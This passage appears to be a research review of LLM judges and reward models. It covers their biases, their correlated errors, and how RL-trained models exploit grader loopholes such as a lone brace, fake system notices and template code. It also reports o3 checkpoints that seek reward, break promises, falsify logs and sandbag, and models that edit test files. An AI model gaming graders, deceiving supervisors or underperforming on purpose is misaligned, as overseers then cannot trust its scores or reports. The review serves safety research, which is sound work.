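Some wrong answers flatter the user. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had compared and rewrote them so that the worse answer agreed with the user or flattered them and the better one did not. They then counted how often a judge that had chosen the better answer before the rewrite switched to the worse one.

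Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched in 8.1% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 9.2% and GPT-3.5 in 39.7%. Models trained as judges generally did worse than general-purpose models, and one of them, Auto-J-13B, switched in 50.3%. Two of Skywork AI's reward models switched in 10.5% and 13.7% of cases. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some of this switching is probably chance. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. The researchers also discarded rewritten pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict no longer matched the human preference, so the test may leave out the flattery that most affects models' verdicts.

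Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They sent each original prompt twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that share from their results. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer did not sway any of the five enough to meet the researchers' definition of a bias.

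Tone still affected the new judges as much as the old ones. The new judges also tended to switch away from the better answer when the researchers padded it or added an invented citation. On the pairs used to test tone and padding, the changes lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77%, a larger drop than GPT-4o's from 99% to 87%. But both answers in these pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an angry or padded version of the better answer may have been worse. The judges may also have been right to mark an answer down for an invented citation.

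Cheaper judges have not improved as much. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. The order of the answers biased all eight, and a claimed majority biased five. When told of a majority, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the two typed models built on it changed 26 and 27. Training can require a very large number of verdicts, so developers have a strong reason to choose the cheaper judges.

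An objection from the answer's author would test a judge differently, because it comes after the verdict and may contain a good argument. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, but those assistants were not grading anyone else's work. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test in which adding an observer's opinion to the input reversed 12.1% of one typed decision model's decisions, compared with 4.6% when two unrelated sentences were added.

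In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds. When a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, faced a much stronger one, the final verdicts were about 30 percentage points more accurate than those of the first round. A judge that gives way to an objection may therefore be improving its verdict. But the program recorded any first-round verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for answer A, and nobody logged how often this happened, so some of the gain may be an artefact.

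None of these experiments let whoever wrote an answer dispute its rejection. An experiment that did would have to include both mistaken and correct rejections, to test whether the judge reverses only the mistaken ones.

### Why a jury of models adds little

Developers often ask several judges, or the same judge several times, and take the majority verdict. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between mistakes, where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972. For MiniMax models it was 0.664 to 0.706.

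They also give a formula for a jury's accuracy at a given correlation. It treats each question as having its own probability that a vote on it will be correct. Applied to a judge that is right 80% of the time, it gives these results for a jury of five:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 80% |

In the experiments, this formula predicted the accuracy of same-model juries to within two percentage points. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight points. Five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but correlation doesn't explain why the gain was so small. A single vote was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

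Juries that combined different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The 14 judges in the study by Jain and colleagues came from several companies, yet all 14 missed the same 26% of invalid comments. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment only about 2% of the time.

Majority voting caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. As with human raters, making the votes independent would not have helped, because most judges missed most of these errors. Jain and colleagues caught 30.9% by rejecting any comment that at least four of the 14 judges rejected, and this rule still approved 95.5% of valid comments. Independent judges with the error rates in the earlier example would have caught 48% under the same rule and rejected almost no valid comments. The researchers needed human labels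 to find that four was the best threshold.

### Stricter, newer and larger judges

A judge that catches more errors may also reject more correct answers. The strictest judge in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of invalid comments but approved only 83.8% of valid ones. If 7.5% of comments are invalid, then out of every 100 comments it would reject about 15 valid ones and catch about four invalid ones. It would approve 81% of all comments when 92.5% are valid, while the lenient judge would approve 94%. The lenient judge therefore gives the better estimate of average quality, although it lets through far more errors.

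Some judge models are too strict more often than they are too lenient. Thakur and colleagues had 13 judge models grade answers to trivia questions using an answer key. Most leaned toward approval when unsure, but those that agreed best with people wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly approved. Some judges even rejected answers that matched the answer key exactly.

How many errors a judge catches also depends on the kind of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" when the correct answer was "Edward VI". The workers in the study by Beck and colleagues also spotted some kinds of error well and others poorly.

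Newer and larger judges often do better, but not always. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of those of the more capable MiniMax-M2.7. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. In the empty-answer tests, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 approved fewer empty answers than the 32B and 72B versions. The smallest version approved the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with people's.

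### Judges and people on the same task

Thakur and colleagues compared automated judges with people on the same trivia task. Three people graded 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority of the three about 98.5% of the time. On a 100-point scale that corrects for chance agreement, people scored 96 and the best judge 88. This suggests people were more reliable, but agreement doesn't measure how often a grader approves wrong answers. The people's verdicts also set the standard, so a judge that correctly disagreed with them would have lost points.

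The other figures come from tasks too different to compare. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study approved more than 75% of invalid comments, while the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study approved about 30% of wrong programs before the model's training. But the programmers could run the code they were grading, and about half of it was wrong. The judges were assessing comments about code, and few of the comments were invalid.

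With an answer key, strong judges catch most plainly wrong answers, although they can still approve empty ones. Without a key, a developer can't assume that replacing human raters with judges will reduce false approvals. The experts who labelled comments for Jain and colleagues spent about 200 hours on about 5,000 comments, an average of less than two and a half minutes each. That is no longer than the shortest deadlines Alba reported at Google. The experts' labels defined which comments were valid, so the study can't show how many errors they missed.

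## Which wrongly approved outputs does training reinforce?

Researchers disagree about how much harm a grader's errors do in training. Some have found that a model learns nearly as well from a checker that is often wrong, while others expect the model to learn to exploit any loophole. These views can be reconciled by separating random errors from repeated ones. Random errors mostly cancel out. A model can learn a habit from errors that a grader repeats, but only if it produces the wrongly approved output often enough for training to reinforce it.

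### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose a checker approves every correct program and 15% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, a particular wrong program passes on about 15 of 100 attempts. A correct program passes on all 100, so training still favours the correct one. But a checker with the same false-positive rate might approve the same 15% of wrong programs every time, such as those that fail only on an empty list. Those programs also pass on all 100 attempts, so they earn the same reward as correct ones.

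The evidence that training tolerates errors comes mainly from random ones. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed some of a checker's verdicts on purpose and drew new errors on each pass through the data. According to Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, they saw little damage with up to 15% of verdicts wrong. They also varied the two kinds of error separately and recorded the best average unit-test score that each run reached:

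| | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false negatives | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% false negatives | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% false negatives | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved, a difference statisticians call Youden's $J$. With both error rates at 30%, $J$ is 0.4, so right answers still receive more reward on average, but by a smaller margin. With both at 50%, $J$ is zero, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be approved. The model can't have reached its score of 0.781 at those error rates by learning about correctness from the verdicts, so it could probably write many of these programs already. The runs also share a single random seed, so small differences between cells mean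 little, and Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally worse than the other.

Repeated errors have less predictable effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built systematic errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning only slowed, levelled off too early or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted the outcome well. Because the researchers chose the errors, the experiment doesn't show which errors real graders make or which of them a model would find.

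### Exposure

A judge may have a hundred loopholes, but training can reinforce only those that the model stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. The exposure of a loophole is the number of rewards it can expect to earn in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the loophole, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

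Suppose the model writes 256 answers a step and 1% of them consist of a lone "{". If the judge accepts such answers 60% of the time, the model is rewarded for about 1.5 of them a step (256 × 0.01 × 0.6). This number is the loophole's exposure. If 2% of the answers are a lone "{", the exposure is about 3.1. In the main experiments, the model never exploited a loophole whose exposure was below 1.92, so it probably wouldn't have learned to exploit this one at 1%, but it might have at 2%.

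Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language-model judge compared each answer with the answer key, and its verdict was the only reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. They studied 14 patterns known to fool judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters, a bare assertion that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice telling the grader to approve.

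Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the original model fell into any of the 14 groups, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They made three starting models this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the training examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Without this step, the two factors in the formula might have been correlated, for instance because judges favor the formats that models tend to use.

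The researchers then did 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the model produced most often in only two. In five, it ranked first on neither measure.

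The false-positive rate alone was still informative. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the runs with the four main judges, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of several accepted patterns the model will exploit first. The evidence for this is strong but narrow, because the 12 runs started from only three models.

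A judge's overall accuracy, by contrast, could be a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its predecessor. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and its predecessor in one. The accuracy test hardly measures this weakness because ordinary answers almost never consist of a brace. The policy never exploited xVerify, a judge that accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

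### Two patterns in competition

In the main runs, planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let in by accident. So Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two patterns each, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the model's own habits predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

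| Pattern | Share of the starting model's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | First, at step 60 |
| Claim of a proof, with no proof given | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| | | | | |
| Lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | First, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Later, at step 50 |
| | | | | |
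| Claim of a proof, with no proof given | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | First, at step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Training favored a more common pattern over the unproved claim in the first pair, but favored the unproved claim in the third, even though the alternative was again more common. The judge was the same both times, but the starting model produced the unproved claim at a different rate.

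Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by that point, so exploitation of a pattern with twice the exposure began in about half the time. The formula fitted to these runs predicts that exploitation begins at about step 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 43 for 6.2. In the runs with two patterns, exploitation began earlier than the formula's central estimate, but always within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

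"Thought process:" is an exception to the threshold of 1.92 because it spread after another pattern had become dominant. Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. At the start, most answers are honest attempts at hard problems and the judge accepts about a fifth of them, so almost any loophole beats the average. Once most answers are a lone "{", the judge accepts about 69% of them, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still spread. "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, had replaced the brace by the end of the run. In six of the runs with planted patterns, a new pattern also replaced the dominant one, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often. Exposure therefore predicts which loophole spreads first, while the false-positive rate matters more for which patterns spread later, as long as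 the model still produces them at all.

This also limits how much a patch can help. In four further runs, the team blocked one pattern with a fixed rule and used exposure to predict which pattern the model would exploit first. The predictions were correct in three of the four runs. Blocking a pattern that the model had previously exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the model exploited another. If a developer fixes the one loophole that training has uncovered but the judge has others with high exposure, the model will probably exploit one of those soon.

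### Why hard questions matter

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the model solved it on one or two of eight attempts, and easy if it solved it on five to seven. In runs with planted patterns, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones, even though some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4.

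The explanation lies in how GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. In a group of eight where the judge approves a share $q$ of the answers, each approved answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge approves only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it approves six, each gets about 0.54. On a hard problem, a fake answer that fools the judge is often the only approved answer in its group, so the update pushes strongly toward it. On an easy problem, the judge also approves several correct answers, so the push toward the fake is weaker. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled approved about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted fake carried about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem.

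Training encourages a pattern when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer, so rejected fakes matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time but only 20% of all answers, training encourages the pattern. If it accepts 65% of all answers, training discourages the same pattern, even though it is often rewarded. Lyu and colleagues built a second score that accounts for this, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause, but the results are what the arithmetic predicts.

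A model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer in a group passes, so developers have good reason to train on hard questions. But those are also the questions where a false approval has the greatest effect.

The study's main limitation is that the model never exploited a judge in the three runs without planted patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 natural examples, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about a seventieth of the lowest level at which a pattern took over. The policy was also small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the researchers looked only for patterns they already knew. However, the empty answers that prompted the tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues arose in training without planting.

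### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

The 14 patterns are tricks that no honest solver would use, but most false approvals in code training involve ordinary mistakes. A weak set of tests will pass an incorrect program that somebody might write in good faith. These errors also repeat, because the same program passes the same tests every time. Zhang ran a preregistered experiment on them, fixing the design and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

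MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and another project added about a hundred more. Zhang trained two copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. He repeated this with five random seeds, then used the added tests to score both versions on new tasks.

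The model trained on weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, it did only 0.20 points worse. With 95% confidence, the gap on new tasks is no more than about 0.75 points, half the size Zhang had decided in advance to treat as important. In this experiment, weak tests inflated the training score but did little harm to performance on new tasks.

Zhang also predicted where the false approvals would occur. Before training, he drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the added ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with the false approvals on each task during training. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

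A program can fail the added tests and still be correct, because some of those tests are faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 48% contained real errors, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an added test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. His estimate was 69% under his first set of rules and fell as he made more allowances for faulty tests.

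Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made, and that the model did not learn new ones from them. False approvals made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a share that should have grown more if the model had been learning to exploit the tests. The model also didn't settle on one trick, since all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong on the task with the largest persistent leak were different from one another. When he kept only the programs from untrained models that passed the weak tests, he found most of the same wrong outputs.

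The way GRPO assigns rewards helps explain this. When a right program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. Training reinforces wrong programs alone only if no right program passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed. Also, a wrong program can earn a reward only on its own task, whereas a judge that accepts "{" rewards it on nearly any question.

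Two other small models gave similar results for where false approvals occurred. One of the three models improved slightly less on new tasks with leaky tests after training on weak tests, but for another the difference was reversed. Zhang also doubled the length of training for two of the models and found no increase in false approvals, though for one the experiment was too small to rule out an increase. Short Python tasks leave little room for an elaborate exploit, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

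### Errors that spread to new questions

If a wrongly approved answer helps the model on only one question, the damage should be limited to that question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs with two models, one of 7 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above half.

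Models mostly learned wrong answers that a judge approved for particular training questions, with little effect on new questions. On training questions, a judge approved wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that always approved the same arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it approved 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on training questions, which means that the model had memorised the approved ones. On new questions, it approved 35–36%, no more than expected by chance.

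A grader's repeated errors therefore spread only if they are tied to a feature the model can recognise in a new question or reproduce in a new answer. The model can reproduce an answer's form, such as its length. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An answer that is just a single brace is an extreme case, because it is the same for every question.

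A model can also learn a pattern of grader errors that is specific to one kind of question. In this set-up, when the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, "I don't know" earns more reward than that answer. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to training questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, although none of them had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states.

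To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and left the rest of the training unchanged. With a grader as lenient as the answer key, the model refused to answer 5% of new questions about former capitals when all 12 training answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The model could still produce the correct answers. When the researchers prevented models trained by strict judges from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in about 95% of the cases it had refused.

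A developer could easily miss such a loss. Overall, the model refused about as often as one trained with equally strict random rejections, and only a breakdown by kind of question showed the difference. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges doubted the same answers.

Correct verdicts on single answers also had little effect on other questions. Even training with graders that knew the right answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. Yue and Vance therefore tried a grader that did not know the answers. It approved an answer if at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model agreed on it, and where there was no such answer it rewarded only "I don't know". Models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of those trained with an answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the former capitals. The exception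 was a model that was overconfident on one set of questions, where the vote approved too many wrong answers.

These results cover short factual answers, and a penalty during training kept the models close to where they started. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of answers to new questions changed, so errors may spread to more questions when a model is freer to change.

### Exploits that nobody planted

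An exploit that nobody had planted appeared when researchers at Meta trained an agent for a simulated smartphone. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence. The checker requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge free text. In search tasks, it checks only the message in which the agent gives its answer.

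During reinforcement learning, the agent began to put increasingly complex code into these messages. In one example, it writes that it will name the user's most frequent contact, then fills the message with nested template commands and never names anyone. The code overwhelmed the judge, which approved the messages. Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on message style, and the exploit stopped.

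The increasing complexity suggests that the agent developed the trick during training, whereas Zhang's models only kept making errors they already made. But Froger and colleagues don't report how many runs showed the trick, how common it became, or whether the untrained agent ever wrote such messages, so nobody can calculate the trick's exposure.

They also tested their checker on 450 runs that people had labelled. Of the runs it approved, 99% were successful, compared with 53% of those approved by a language-model judge working alone. The runs came from a range of models, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the checker would do against a model trained to satisfy it, and training had exposed the weakness in the first version.

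The non-profit research group EleutherAI had the opposite experience. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in the checkers. Some flaws were very easy to exploit, for instance by adding a particular comment to the code, and the problem descriptions contained hints. The team expected models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed checkers missed.

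This fits the exposure formula but is hard to reconcile with the claim that training finds every loophole. The checkers readily accepted the exploits, and the models could find some of them when asked. When not asked, the models presumably tried too few exploits for training to reinforce.

The team then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Two models that are about equally able to cheat can therefore differ greatly in how often they try, and a developer who audits only the checker would miss this. EleutherAI suspects that its Qwen models learned to hack so slowly because they rarely tried to, but it has not shown that GPT-OSS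 learns faster in reinforcement learning.

### What larger runs would have to show

The controlled experiments used small models and at most 800 training steps. A larger run might differ because it samples more answers. If an exploit appears in one answer in 100,000, a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would be expected to produce it less than once, while a run of 16 million answers would produce it about 160 times. But those rewards would be scattered among millions of others, and the threshold of 1.92 answers per step comes from steps of 256 answers, so it equals 0.75% of the model's answers. Nobody has tested whether such rare rewards add up in larger runs or are averaged out.

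A convincing test would train a large model against a judge it could plausibly fool, without planting anything. The researchers would first sample the starting model, measure the exposure of every suspicious pattern and record which one they expected to take over. A hidden, more accurate checker would then show what the model exploited and when. If exposure again predicted which loophole the model exploited first, developers could use it to decide which flaws to repair before training.

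By Zhang's criteria, ordinary coding errors would be growing if wrong programs made up a rising share of those that pass the tests, or if there were more groups in which every passing program is wrong. Researchers would also have to check whether the untrained model already made the same errors, or they could mistake selection for learning.

The strongest evidence against this approach would be an exploit that never appeared in a large sample from the starting model. The code in the Gaia2 messages may have been such an exploit, built up in small steps that each received slightly more approval than the last. An audit before training can't assign an exposure to an exploit the model has not yet produced, so developers would have to repeat the audit as the model changes.

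## Do models trained for approval seek it in new situations?

A model trained for approval may learn a narrow trick, such as answering with a lone "{", that works on one careless judge. It may instead learn to work out what its grader will approve, a skill it can use on new tasks and with new graders. Once the model has found a loophole often enough for training to reinforce it, the trick and the skill earn the same reward, so a developer can't tell from the score which one the model has learned.

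### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a motive, unlike reward hacking, which is the behaviour of earning a high grade without doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers "4".

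*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter post about the same work, explains that bad behaviour and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may mark every difficult test as "skip" out of habit, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly for as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour. Flattery like that of the GPT-4o update doesn't require reward-seeking either, since training can make flattery a habit.

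A developer can remove a trick by blocking it, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader no longer rewards that trick. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a reward-seeker that predicts its graders well gets full marks in training, so training doesn't penalise it. It may do equally well on safety tests and could then stop behaving well when it predicts that nobody is grading.

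### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of reward-seeking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI did this for part of the training of o3, one of its reasoning models, before any safety training. It looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given.

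Metagaming became more common during training, both in safety tests and in hard engineering tasks. In the safety tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no safety tests. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model reasoning more.

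Safety training then had mixed effects. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the log scenario stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them.

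Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

However, written reasoning is an unreliable measure. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some cases the model aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

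A model that does explain its actions may present cheating as legitimate problem-solving. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale. According to Thaman, models often described the exploit this way.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure how its behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simplest, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model that had to choose between a grader's preference and the users' preference chose the users', explaining that graders would reward this. A reward-seeking model can thus look loyal to users when it detects that it is being tested.

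So the researchers implant the belief through training. For each belief, they have a language model write about 4,600 articles, memos and transcripts from a fictional world in which the belief is true, then train the model under study on them. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, because otherwise the model could imitate the models it had read about.

A single belief would not be enough. Suppose that the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. A model that then writes comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early experiments, models made inferences of this kind. The final method therefore always gives a second party the opposite preference, and it trains two copies of the model with the preferences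 swapped. The measure is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that have feature $f$, such as comprehensions. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. A model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always obeys the other party has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, even if it writes comprehensions 90% of the time.

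When a habit is already that strong, its rate has little room to rise, so the researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of rate / (1 − rate). A rise from 90% to 97% is a gap of 1.28 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 57% is a gap of 0.28.

### Broken promises during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stage of o3's training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law each against each of the others. This required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint.

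Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had changed how the model responded to graders in particular. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on short programming problems but unevenly on other tests, such as a set of longer exercises in which the model works as an agent.

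A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

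| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader over OpenAI's leadership in both conditions. It had broken the promise at about the same rate before it read any of the documents, so the 87% rate afterwards doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A developer who tested such a model where it expected honesty to be graded would conclude that it keeps its word.

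In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader would probably only run the unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking. The overall pattern also appeared in the log-falsification scenario, where the gap grew from small at the early checkpoint to large at the late one.

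### Models with known loyalties

To check that the method didn't find a gap in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please graders, the gap between graders and users was 81 points. On three other tests, though, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning toward graders.

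A harder check used two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points before this training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5.

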